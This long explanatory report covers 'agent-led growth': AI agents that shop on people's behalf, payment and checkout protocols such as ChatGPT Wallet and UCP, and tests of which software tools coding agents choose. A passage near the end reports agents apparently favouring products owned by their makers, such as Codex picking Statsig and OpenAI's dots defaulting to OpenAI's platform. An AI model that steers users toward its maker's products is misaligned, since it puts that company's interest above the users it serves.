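# Agent-led growth: how AI agents that shop and choose for people could change consumer choice, advertising and platform profits

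## What is agent-led growth, and what would it change?

Agent-led growth is the idea that companies will increasingly gain customers because AI agents find, choose or use their products on people's behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on a person's instruction, such as finding and buying a product. The name comes from business software, but the idea covers any purchase a person could hand over to an agent.

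A person who needs a showerhead might type a few words into a search engine and scroll past several adverts to reach the ordinary results. An article on the best showerheads has more adverts beside the text. On a marketplace such as Amazon, some of the products near the top are sponsored listings, which sellers have paid for. The shopper compares prices and reviews for half an hour, then buys one.

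Now suppose the same person asks an agent to find and buy a well-reviewed showerhead under $60 that fits a standard pipe. The agent reads the pages, compares the products, and either recommends one or buys it. The search company, the publisher and the marketplace have no chance to show the shopper an advert.

James Cadwallader, who runs the marketing software company Profound, has used ChatGPT for the research half of this. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *From SEO to Agent-Led Growth*, he recalls asking it for help with a showerhead and finding that it drew on 65 web pages. He estimates that in ordinary search, the top four or five links get 95% of the value, because people have little time or patience for the rest.

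### Two meanings and a short history

The term "agent-led growth" covers two practices. *Agent-led growth* (Behrend, 2026), an article for the investment firm Insight Partners, calls them the supply side and the demand side. On the supply side, companies use agents to sell. Expertise AI's *Introducing Agent-Led Growth* (2026) pitches agents that start conversations with visitors to a client's website, identify likely buyers, and book a meeting or handle the sale. On the demand side, buyers use agents to research vendors, compare and test products, and then recommend one or start the purchase.

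Behrend treats the supply side as an efficiency gain on existing methods, which seems right. A firm that automates its sales calls cuts its costs, but its customers still compare products themselves. Demand-side growth, Behrend writes, "changes whose funnel it is". Marketers use "funnel" to mean the path from first hearing of a product to paying for it. Only the demand side has much bearing on consumer choice and advertising, so the term "agent-led growth" is best kept for that side.

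Agent-led growth has two predecessors, sales-led and product-led growth, which also come from software. OpenView's *What Is Product-Led Growth (PLG)?* traces the history from the 1980s, when growth was sales-led and vendors sent salespeople to win over senior IT managers in long, expensive deals. Subscriptions and web browsers later moved the decision to heads of department, who researched products before they would talk to anyone. From about 2010, product-led companies such as Slack and Dropbox let employees sign up and try the product for themselves, and relied mainly on that experience to persuade them.

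OpenView, a venture investor, named that last stage product-led growth (PLG). Its *Inventing Product-Led Growth* (2022) recounts how Blake Bartlett, a partner there, collected more than 100 candidate names, kept the one that sounded good and first tried it on a company founder in May 2016. In 2018 the firm set a goal to "Put PLG on the map". It held stakes in companies that it presented as models of the approach, but the label caught on well beyond OpenView's circle, and by 2021 chief executives of listed companies were using it with their shareholders.

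Agent-led growth has followed a similar course, only faster. A newsletter essay, *AI-led growth* (2024), described a coming stage in which AI informs or makes the customer's main decision. It is harder to establish who first used the term "agent-led growth". Cadwallader credited Sonya Huang of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, but was a guest on Huang's podcast at the time. Huang was using the term by 16 January 2026, the date of an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang declare AGI has arrived* (2026). In that interview, she described a progression from sales-led to product-led to agent-led growth. Expertise AI used the term for its selling agents in February, and Behrend used it for buying agents in March. In April, Sequoia held an invitation-only session called "Agent Led Growth" with Cadwallader as the speaker, according to the firm's *RSVP for Sequoia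 AI Builders Salon*.

Nearly everyone in this history stands to gain if the idea is right. Insight discloses investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Profound sells companies help with how AI assistants describe them. Stripe, a payments company that has published much on the subject, sells the tools agents use to pay. Remarks that cut against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. Payments Dive reported that Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, described shopping by agent as "overhyped too early in some corners" in their annual letter. In *Agentic commerce under the hood*, a conference session published by Stripe, a product manager from Ashley, the American furniture company, said the company had not "sold a ton" through AI assistants, although it had been ready by Black Friday. Behrend's best evidence comes from the software tools that coding agents pick for programmers,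 a market that may be a poor guide to how agents choose consumer products such as showerheads.

### From assistance to delegation

An AI system can handle a small part of a purchase or nearly all of it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes mainly by who selects the product. Under assistance, the AI narrows or explains the options and the person chooses. Amazon's Rufus, which answers questions about products and suggests alternatives, works this way. Under delegation, the AI chooses the product, though the person may still have to approve the purchase. A single service can offer both assistance and delegation.

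Within each mode there are smaller steps:

| Step | What the AI does | What the person still does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain (assistance) | Answers questions about products | Compares, chooses, pays | Will this showerhead fit an old pipe? |
| Shortlist (assistance) | Narrows the field to a few | Chooses, pays | Three ideas for a sister's birthday present |
| Choose, then ask (delegation) | Picks one product and prepares the order | Approves or refuses | A nonstop return flight under $500 |
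| Choose and buy (delegation) | Picks and pays within limits | Sets the limits | The cheapest suitable printer paper, whenever stocks run low |
| Anticipate (delegation) | Decides that a purchase is due and makes it | Keeps it or sends it back | School supplies that arrive before term |

A good match does not by itself justify moving down the table to more delegation. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) gives the case of a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted wide-toed pair. Whether the agent should buy them without asking also depends on whether the product information resolves the concern about fit, whether the shopper can return them, how the price compares with what the shopper usually pays, and whether there is a real need to hurry. The three researchers, who work for the research arm of the Japanese fashion retailer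 ZOZO, had fifteen people play the part of such shoppers across 270 cases and say how far the agent could go alone. Answers varied from person to person, but the most common was that the agent should confirm first. No money was at stake, but the answers suggest that a good deal of delegation would stop at the approval step, where the shopper sees one product but not its rivals.

Stripe's own scale has five levels. Allison Xu, who works on its agent products, explained them using the example of buying a dress for a holiday in Spain. At level one, Xu names the exact dress and the agent fills in the forms. At level two, Xu only describes the dress, and at level three, the agent remembers Xu's taste. At level four, Xu gives the agent a budget and it handles the rest. At level five, the dress arrives weeks before the trip without Xu asking for it. Stripe places most consumer use at levels one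 and two.

At level one, an agent completes the purchase but the person has done all the choosing, so it is not delegation by Guo and colleagues' definition. Any count of "purchases by agents" that includes these orders will overstate how much choosing agents do.

Stripe's example also conflicts with the other main attempt at a scale. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegation works best when the shopper can state in advance what they want, a machine can check whether the result is right, and a mistake does little harm or can be undone. Printer paper meets all three conditions and a honeymoon meets none. A dress for a summer wedding gets the paper's lowest rating for delegation even though little is at stake, because people work out what they want from a dress by looking at dresses. That dress is close to the purchase Stripe uses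 to illustrate full automation.

The two sources disagree about whether a long record of someone's taste can replace that person's own looking through the options. Neither tests this. Abdollahpouri and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they work at Spotify, whose business is music, a product they would leave people to choose for themselves.

### Aggregation theory

Who does the choosing matters commercially because of where profits accumulate on the internet. The best-known account of this is *Aggregation Theory*, a 2015 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in his newsletter, Stratechery. Thompson divides every consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users, and argues that a company makes outsized profits by monopolising one of these parts or tying two of them together. Before the internet, reaching people was expensive, so distributors gained most by tying themselves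 to supply. A newspaper, for example, controlled the main way to reach readers in its area, produced the articles they read, and earned its money from advertisers who wanted to reach the same readers.

The internet made that route almost free. It costs next to nothing to send an article to one more reader, open an account or take a payment. Once any supplier can reach anyone, owning a distribution route is worth little, and users face far more than they can sort through. The advantage passes to whichever company best helps them find things. Users go to that company, suppliers follow and accept its terms, and the wider supply attracts more users. Google did this to publishers. It let readers go straight to a single article instead of a whole newspaper, listed that article alongside competing ones, and sold adverts using what it knew about the searcher.

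Thompson calls such a company an aggregator, and in Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* (2017) he set three criteria for one. It has a direct relationship with its users, through payment, an account or habit. It serves each additional user at no additional cost. And because suppliers come to where the users are, new customers become cheaper to win as it grows, whereas for most businesses they become more expensive. Aggregators differ in what they pay for supply. Netflix has to buy its programmes and Uber has to vet its drivers, while websites try to be found by Google and charge it nothing.

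Amazon's own retail business fails the second test because every order uses warehouses and vans. Its marketplace for outside merchants comes closer to passing, because the merchants bear those costs. A looser definition, which covers both Google and Amazon, is more useful for thinking about agents. Under it, an aggregator is a company that holds the direct relationship with users and makes suppliers compete to reach them.

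The legal scholar Tim Wu objected to this theory, arguing that costs online are not zero and that if the best service won, Google would have no need to pay Apple billions to be the default search engine on its devices. Thompson agreed that defaults matter, and estimated that losing a quarter of the searches made on Apple devices would cost Google $6.7 billion in American revenue. But he maintained that such deals had added to Google's dominance without creating it. Wu's point has some force for agents, since whichever agent comes preinstalled on a phone would have the same advantage.

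In the same reply, Thompson noted that people do not strictly need an aggregator. Anyone can type in an airline's web address, but most people search because it is easier. Agents offer a competing way to make this easier, so some expect them to weaken today's aggregators and others expect them to become the next aggregators.

### How aggregators earn, and what an agent might take away

Some aggregators make money from advertising and others from a share of sales. Google sells most of its adverts through automatic, self-service auctions, so selling one more costs it almost nothing. Advertising suits services with a vast number of users who pay nothing. App stores have fewer users and take a share of what those users spend. Marketplaces often do both, taking a commission on each sale and charging sellers for sponsored listings, which are in effect search adverts inside the shop.

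The take rate combines these charges into one number, the share of a sale's value that the intermediary keeps through commissions, fees or advertising. Suppose a marketplace charges a 15% commission on a $40 showerhead, which is $6, and the seller spends another $4 on sponsored listings for each one sold. The marketplace keeps $10, a take rate of 25%. If shoppers' agents buy on the same site but ignore the sponsored listings, sellers have little reason to keep buying them, and the take rate falls towards 15%. If the agents order from the manufacturer's own website instead, the marketplace earns nothing.

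Guo and colleagues include the second of these losses in their economic model. In the model, an AI that can reach outside sellers gives shoppers better options but also draws purchases away from the products on which the platform earns commission. Amazon has taken that risk with its Buy for Me feature, which completes orders with outside merchants at the customer's request.

Advertising income is more exposed because it depends on a person seeing the ad. Abdollahpouri and colleagues say that sponsored placements lose their effect when no human sees the list. However, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an experimental study of shopping agents, found that the AI models penalized products with a sponsored tag but were still strongly influenced by a product's position on the page. Cadwallader extends the concern to publishers whose pages the agents read, since advertisers have no reason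 to pay for space on pages that people have stopped visiting.

The size of these changes depends on how much of their shopping people delegate to agents. A shopper who gets a shortlist from an agent still looks at options, and a company could sell places on that list. But if the agent does all the looking, platforms may have less attention to sell, and the part of their take rate that comes from adverts may shrink.

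## How does an AI agent find, choose and pay for a product?

Suppose the shopper who wants a showerhead under $60 gives the job to a "dot", one of OpenAI's personal AI agents. Dots can search for products and, since 13 November 2026, pay for them through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. At least four companies are involved in the order, and each sees a different part of the purchase. They are OpenAI, the shop, the processor that collects the shop's card payments, and the card network, such as Visa.

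### One purchase, step by step

The instruction goes to OpenAI, which receives the budget, the pipe size and anything else the shopper mentions, such as a leak or a landlord who is paying. Shops don't yet know about the request.

To search for products, the dot can then open shops' web pages, and ChatGPT can also draw on product feeds, which are files that sellers send to OpenAI to describe their goods. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for sellers, a feed contains descriptions, prices, stock levels, pictures and delivery options, and sellers can refresh it as often as every 15 minutes. Sellers can improve their ranking by adding reviews and "performance signals". According to OpenAI's *Get Started*, the company accepts feeds only from approved partners. A shop sees a visit when the dot opens its page, but it may see nothing when ChatGPT considers it only through its feed, because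 OpenAI already has the file.

OpenAI's models then draw up the shortlist and pick a product. When a dot compares showerheads, OpenAI learns which ones it looked at and rejected, valuable information that Amazon would get if people compared them on its site.

The agent needs the shopper's approval before it can pay. The shopper has already added a card to the wallet, which they only have to do once. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the shopper reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the shopper authorised the agent to buy.

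The card network then issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The agent pays with the token and the charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. Thieves who steal the shop's payment records get the substitute number. The network still sees the card, the shop and the amount, as with any card payment.

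The shop sends the showerhead, remains the seller, and still controls pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. If the showerhead arrives cracked, the shopper complains to the shop and keeps the card's usual protection for eligible disputes over defective goods. The position is less clear if the showerhead works but the dot misread the pipe size. The shopper approved that item with a fingerprint, so the record of authorisation would presumably help the shop.

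OpenAI has initially limited ChatGPT Wallet to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18 and hold an eligible US-issued card. Pro is a paid plan, so the wallet reaches only a small part of ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts at 1.2 billion people a week. OpenAI is taking no cut of purchases for now, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*.

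### Web pages or protocols

A dot with a wallet shops on ordinary websites, much as a person would. It can use a shop's existing checkout, so in principle it can buy from any shop that takes cards. But shops have spent years setting up their websites to keep bots out. OpenAI warned at the launch that some sites may unintentionally block agents, and that fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases and cancel them.

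Pogorelec expects merchants to do most of the adjusting, because shops that set their defences to stop automated checkout now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. In its guidance, OpenAI asks merchants to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests so that a site can verify who sent them. OpenAI is also working with fraud-prevention firms and payment processors so that they recognise purchases by agents. These measures don't help where a company blocks agents deliberately, as Amazon and United Airlines do.

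Alternatively, the agent can skip the page and exchange structured messages with the shop's computers. It checks whether the showerhead is in stock, opens an order, sends the address and passes on the payment. Changes to the page's design can't disrupt this, and the shop knows that it is dealing with an agent and whose it is. But someone has to connect the shop's systems first, and both sides have to use the same message format, which a protocol defines.

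The shop also learns less about its customer this way. In the version OpenAI built for ChatGPT, the assistant collected the buyer's details and delivery address and sent the shop what it needed. The shop worked out tax and delivery options, ran its own fraud checks, charged the payment and accepted or declined the order. It never saw what else the customer had considered, whereas on its own website it would have seen which products the person opened and could have suggested a matching hose.

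Companies mix the two methods. Under the guidance that accompanied ChatGPT Wallet, shops should both let agents through their firewalls and upload product feeds, so an agent could find a product through a feed and then buy it on a web page.

### What the protocols standardise

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It has three parts. The product feed sets a common format for describing goods, and a shop can adopt it without the other two. The checkout part defines the messages for creating, changing and completing an order. The third part, delegated payment, limits what anyone can do with the shopper's payment details. OpenAI sends the shop's payment processor a one-time request with a maximum amount and an expiry date, the processor returns a token, and OpenAI passes the token to the shop.

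Each AI company decides which sellers to admit, so adopting the Agentic Commerce Protocol does not by itself put a shop's goods in front of shoppers. According to the protocol's website, any agent can call a checkout that follows the standard, and the shop can accept or decline particular agents or transactions. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation now lists Meta as a creator alongside Stripe and OpenAI.

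Google announced a rival standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), on 11 January 2026. It developed UCP with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and more than 20 other companies endorsed it, including Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe. Luis Rijo, who runs the marketing news site PPC Land, calculates in *Explaining UCP* (2026) that linking each of fifty AI services to each of fifty retailers would take 2,500 custom connections. A shared standard reduces that to a hundred because each company connects once.

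Under UCP, a shop publishes a file at a standard address on its website, listing the features it supports, such as checkout, discounts and delivery, and the payment services it accepts. The agent reads the file and gives the shop a link to the agent's own profile. The shop's system compares the two and keeps only the features both support. Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, demonstrate the next steps with an imaginary flower shop. The agent asks for a bouquet of red roses, and the shop's server opens an order for $35. The agent sends the discount code 10OFF, and the server returns a new total of $31.50.

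Besides checkout messages, UCP has formats for searching a catalogue, tracking an order after the sale, and linking a shopper's existing account with the shop so that loyalty benefits apply. Under both protocols the shop is the "merchant of record", the company that sells the goods and takes the payment. Its name appears on the card statement, and it handles refunds and disputed charges. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* asks shops to notify ChatGPT when a refund goes through, so that the assistant's record of the order stays correct.

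Payment protocols deal with the narrower problem of showing a bank or shop that a person agreed to a payment that software started. Google Cloud launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to set a global standard for secure payments by agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Google banks on Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for agentic commerce*. UCP works with AP2, and Handa and Gupta write that cryptographic proof of the user's consent backs every authorisation. The research firm Forrester reports that the Chinese payments company Alipay has its own protocol and supports shopping in Alibaba's Qwen app. American card networks also run their own programmes. Mastercard's is called Agent Pay, and ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use American Express's.

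The two shopping standards share so many backers that it is hard to see them as rival camps. In April 2026 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that oversees UCP, so Stripe and Meta now support both standards. Rijo calls Amazon's arrival the surprise, since it had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google eight months earlier. Joining the council commits a company to very little, though. According to Rijo's explainer, last revised in September, only 26 sites had adopted UCP.

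### The short life of Instant Checkout

OpenAI had already tried to bring the whole purchase inside ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced on 29 September 2025 as the first use of the Agentic Commerce Protocol. A user in the United States could, for example, ask for gifts for a ceramics lover, tap "Buy" beside a product from an Etsy seller, and confirm the order, delivery and payment details without leaving the conversation. The seller paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale. OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would follow soon.

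OpenAI promised that products with Instant Checkout would get no preference in its results. But when several sellers offered the same product, one factor in how it ranked them was whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told an investor conference that only about a dozen of the platform's merchants, rather than the expected million, were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 24 March, OpenAI wrote that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". The company would let shops use their own checkouts and concentrate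 on helping people find products.

Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) cites an earlier report that OpenAI's staff had noticed users researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there. Etsy said it had not seen a large volume of sales. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November. Its executive Daniel Danker said that shoppers bought these products at a third of the rate of those that required a click through to Walmart's site.

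The Walmart figure compares two sets of products, so differences between the products may explain some of the gap. Danker's explanation is still plausible. Instant Checkout handled one item at a time, and customers feared that five items would arrive in five boxes. Many already had other items in their Walmart basket and did not want to check out twice.

Retailers also had objections. A senior executive at a large specialty chain said the feature would need live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and in-store collection, among other things, before it was ready. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, asked why a shop would hand over control of its customers and become a supplier of commodities. Aggregation theory predicts that suppliers will make this complaint.

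It is hard to tell how much of Instant Checkout's failure came from shoppers and how much from shops. A dozen Shopify merchants gave people little to buy, but Etsy listed millions of items and sold few of them. People chose the products themselves and ChatGPT only took the orders, so the weak sales are evidence about where people like to pay, not about whether they would let an agent choose.

Retailers moved on to designing their own apps inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app connects to the customer's Walmart account, loyalty benefits and payment methods. Most retailers with such apps still appear to send customers to their own websites to pay, according to Forrester.

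On 15 October 2026 Google began rolling out Universal Cart in its American search service and the Gemini app. The cart holds products from several shops, tracks price cuts and suggests which card to use (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*). The shopper can pay in the cart with Google Pay or move the items to the shop's own site and pay there. Nike, Sephora, Target and Walmart took part from the start, and each shop remains the seller. Google has not disclosed what shops pay to appear.

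The choice of checkout gives retailers some of the flexibility that Instant Checkout lacked, although Google still holds the basket and sees what goes into it. Google also decides which merchants can take part. Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that American merchants could pick their form of checkout once selected. Osmundson (2026) reported in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* that Canadian shoppers gained direct checkout in November.

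### Amazon's Buy for Me and Meta's Muse

Amazon already has the shoppers, so it brings outside shops to them. Its Shop Direct programme shows products that Amazon does not sell. By November 2026 it covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, according to Guo and colleagues. For tens of millions of these products, the customer can also use Buy for Me, in which Amazon's agent places the order with the merchant.

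That is a far larger catalogue than Instant Checkout offered, but these are counts of listings, and Etsy did not lack listings. In a Buy for Me order, Amazon sees the search and the request to buy, even though another company makes the sale. To the merchant, Amazon's agent is an outside agent, meaning one that the shopper brings from another company. Amazon sends its own agent to other shops but keeps outside agents off its own site.

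Meta's assistant, Muse, can research products and buy them with the shopper's approval. Amazon moved to block it almost immediately, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. An assistant that cannot access Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, has a serious gap in what it can compare, however good its judgement.

### How much approval each one needs

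| Service | Who picks the product | What the person does before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout (withdrawn) | The person, from ChatGPT's results | Taps "Buy" and confirms the order, delivery and payment details |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The agent can | Reviews items, total and card, then passes a face, fingerprint or similar check every time |
| Universal Cart | The person | Pays with Google Pay or finishes on the shop's site |
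| Buy for Me | The person, from outside products on Amazon | Asks Amazon to complete the order |
| Muse | The agent can | Approves the purchase |

Each of these services requires the person to approve the specific order. Amazon comes closest to skipping this step with Alexa for Shopping, which can build a basket automatically and handle routine purchases. ChatGPT Wallet has the strictest check because it uses a fingerprint, which takes more deliberate effort than a tap and leaves better evidence that the person agreed.

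OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits they set on spending, product categories or time periods. They would approve the limits in advance, with a biometric check and a clear record. The wallet could then choose and buy a product without asking each time. The record would be weaker evidence in a dispute, though, because it would show only that the shopper had agreed to spend up to $60 on things for the bathroom, whereas today it shows that they agreed to buy this showerhead at this price.

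## Have AI agents already become buyers of software?

AI agents already set up most new databases at some software companies, and in tests they regularly pick the tools a program will use. There is much less evidence that they bring in paying customers. Nearly all the evidence concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software on a person's instructions.

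### Why software came first

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make an app send password-reset emails. The agent can read an email service's documentation, install the service with one command, write the code to connect it to the app, and run a test. If the test fails, the agent gets an error message and tries again. Nobody has to deliver anything, many services are free at low volumes, and the trial takes minutes.

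Sellers have made such trials even quicker. Prisma's *Give your agent a database* describes a one-line command that creates a database within seconds, which expires after 72 hours unless someone opens a link to claim it. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) announces a plugin that lets Claude Code, Codex and other agents run its databases directly.

Having to open an account can still stop an agent from using a product. In one test, Claude Code had to add a login page to a small invoicing app. It wrote its own instead of using Supabase, explaining that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create".

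Programmers may also care less than shoppers about which product the agent chooses. Tunguz (2025) writes in *An Explosive New Distribution Channel* that someone who asks an agent for a web application just wants the website to work and leaves the agent to pick the database and hosting. Tunguz compares the agent to an outsourced procurement team.

### The databases that agents create

Neon, the best-known case, hosts databases, where apps keep records such as customer accounts. It runs them on Postgres, a free, open-source database program. When the data company Databricks agreed to buy Neon in May 2025, it announced that AI agents had created over 80% of Neon's databases, according to Scoop's *Databricks Agrees To Acquire Neon To Deliver Serverless Postgres For Developers* (2025). Tunguz quoted a better-known version from the same month, that agents create Neon databases at four times the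 rate of human developers. The two figures are equivalent, since 80% against 20% is four to one.

Agents' share of new Neon databases rose from 0.1% to 80% in two years, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. It seems to have levelled off since. In *How agentic software development will change databases*, Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin again put the ratio of agent-created to human-created databases at roughly four to one for Lakebase, Databricks' own database service, which uses Neon's technology.

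Supabase also hosts Postgres databases, along with logins, file storage and other things an app needs. In June 2026 it said that "some kind of AI tool" had launched more than 60% of its new databases, according to Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week*. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) gave the same 60% in December, while *Supabase*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates about 70%.

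These percentages depend on loose definitions. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described Neon's databases as "spun up by code, not humans" in CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain*, a description that could also cover databases created by ordinary scripts. Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, conceded in August that it is hard to define which databases to attribute to AI.

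The number of databases is also a poor measure of the number of customers. On Lakebase, the average project has about ten branches, which are copies of a database made to test a change. Pandis and colleagues also report that in about half of agent-built applications, the database's computing power runs for less than ten seconds. One agent working for one person can therefore add many databases to the total and abandon nearly all of them.

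### Who chose the tool?

Neon's 80% is the agents' share of Neon's databases. It does not measure how often agents prefer Neon to its rivals, and in many cases they never had the choice. According to Neon's *AI agents*, the app-building service Replit made Neon the database behind its own agents, which were creating thousands of databases a day. Lovable, another app builder, includes Supabase in its product, so someone who describes an app to Lovable may end up with a Supabase database that neither they nor the agent picked.

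Claude Code is more likely to be choosing software itself, because people often let it pick the tools. Supabase's press release, *Announcing Multigres to scale Postgres for the largest workloads on the planet*, names it as the largest contributor to new databases in 2026. But some users will have asked for Supabase by name or installed its plugin first, so this doesn't isolate the agent's own choices either.

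The most cited test result is that Claude Code picked Resend, a service that sends emails for apps, in 63% of email tasks. It comes from *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, which Ong and Vikati (2026) published through their company, Amplifying. They gave Claude Code four small starter projects and 100 open-ended prompts, with five phrasings for each of 20 categories. The prompts included "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use", and none named a tool. They ran each combination three times on each of three Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reset the project after every prompt.

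Ong and Vikati collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code, then had it read each one and record the main tool recommended. It identified a main tool in 2,073 of them. They acknowledge that using the same agent to give the responses and classify them could bias the results.

Email accounted for 135 responses, of which 102 had an identifiable pick. Resend was the pick in 64 of those, which gives the 63%, or 47% of all 135 responses. SendGrid, an older rival, was the main pick only seven times, though Claude Code offered it as an alternative 55 times.

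The project mattered as much as the model, as Amplifying's *Resend* shows in its breakdown of the email picks:

| Project | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project-management website (Next.js) | 71% | 100% | 93% |
| Invoicing app (React) | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Data-processing service (Python) | 21% | 30% | 50% |

Some of this gap has a practical cause. Websites built with Next.js often run on hosting that cannot keep a connection to a mail server open, so they need an outside service. A Python server can send its own mail, and Claude Code often wrote the code for that.

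Claude Code built its own solution in 252 of the 2,073 cases, or 12%. The rate was 22% for email and 69% for feature flags, which switch parts of an app on or off. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the home-made solutions by hand and judged about 80% of them genuine, so the true rate is probably a little lower.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts in summer 2026 with two later Anthropic models, which wrote their own code more often. Fable 5 did so in 21% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 20.5%, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5 on the same count. Resend's share fell to 52%. Fable added a note to about a third of its home-made solutions naming a product that could replace them later, so some of these may be delayed sales. For all 16 of the caches it built, which hold data for quick reuse, it named Redis, the standard product for the job.

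Agents differ in some of their choices. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared OpenAI's agent with Anthropic's in 12 categories, using five projects and 60 prompts. The two agents had the same favourite in seven categories, and in six of those they preferred writing their own code to using an existing product. Codex picked Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, for 27% of feature-flag tasks, while Claude Code never picked it. Claude Code picked Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63% of the relevant tasks, compared with 13% for Codex, though there were only 30 answers from each agent.

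Amplifying warns that this is only a correlation, which the training data or the amount of documentation could also explain. It later tested OpenAI's dots and found that they build apps on OpenAI's own platform by default, which looks less accidental.

Amplifying makes money by helping tool makers get agents to pick their products, so it benefits if companies worry about these results. But it publishes the wording of its prompts, its counts and a long list of limitations, and it warns that its percentages are not market shares.

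### Who pays?

An agent can create a database, and a platform can choose its supplier, without either of them paying. According to its documentation, Neon offers app-building platforms an "Agent Plan" under which Neon covers the infrastructure costs of their free users. By contrast, Supabase charges Lovable for what the apps of Lovable's users consume.

Sacra estimates that Supabase's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, was $251 million at the end of October 2026. A year earlier Sacra had put it at $70 million, according to Asplund in *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY*, so the estimate rose about 3.6-fold. Over roughly the same year, the number of databases Supabase manages grew more than sixfold, from about 8 million to 50 million. On these estimates, yearly revenue per database fell from about $9 to $5.

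Agents seem to have barely changed how likely developers are to pay. Sacra's *Supabase growth driven by developer volume* reports that in seven months, Supabase's registered developers rose from 4 million to nearly 10 million and its paying customers from 100,000 to over 250,000. The paying share was about 2.5% at both dates. Agents may have brought in many of the new developers, but these figures don't show that agents attract better or worse customers than other routes do.

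According to Sacra, Supabase's founders say that nearly all sign-ups through agents end up with a working database, and that more of them become paying customers because people no longer give up halfway through setup. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the seller without a published comparison. Arkolith lists the figures that would settle the question, including how many databases are still active after 7 or 30 days and how many AI-made projects become paid ones.

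Agents make the old signals of growth less useful. Craft Ventures, an investor in Supabase, says the company used the creation of a first database as an early sign of growth. Setting one up showed some commitment when a person had to do it, but an agent may create one just to try an idea.

### Why these tools?

Clear documentation is the explanation that vendors can most easily act on, but none of the studies above changed a product's documentation and measured how often agents then picked the product. Amplifying sells a service that compares agents' work before and after such changes, but its public demonstrations are hypothetical.

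The evidence that free tiers influence agents' choices is somewhat better. When Fable recommended the analytics company PostHog for feature flags, it cited PostHog's "generous free tier" and the other tools in the same package. But a model's stated reason may not be the real cause, and most competing services have free plans too. Low cost is a better explanation for the number of databases agents create. Neon can start a database in half a second and charges little for an idle one, so agents can create them freely.

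Pandis and colleagues think agents probably choose Postgres because of their training data. They argue that Postgres appears throughout the public code AI models learn from, so agents make fewer mistakes with it than with proprietary databases. Their employer sells Postgres, but the tests partly fit their argument. Claude Code picked Postgres in 58% of database answers and never picked MongoDB, a well-known alternative.

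Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Code mentioned Redux, a popular tool for web apps, 23 times in the February study but never picked it. For a tool that connects JavaScript apps to databases, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 79% of cases, while Opus 4.6 always picked the newer Drizzle. Ong and Vikati suggested that newer training data caused the switch. But Amplifying's later report gives both models the same training cutoff, August 2025, so some other difference in their training must explain the switch.

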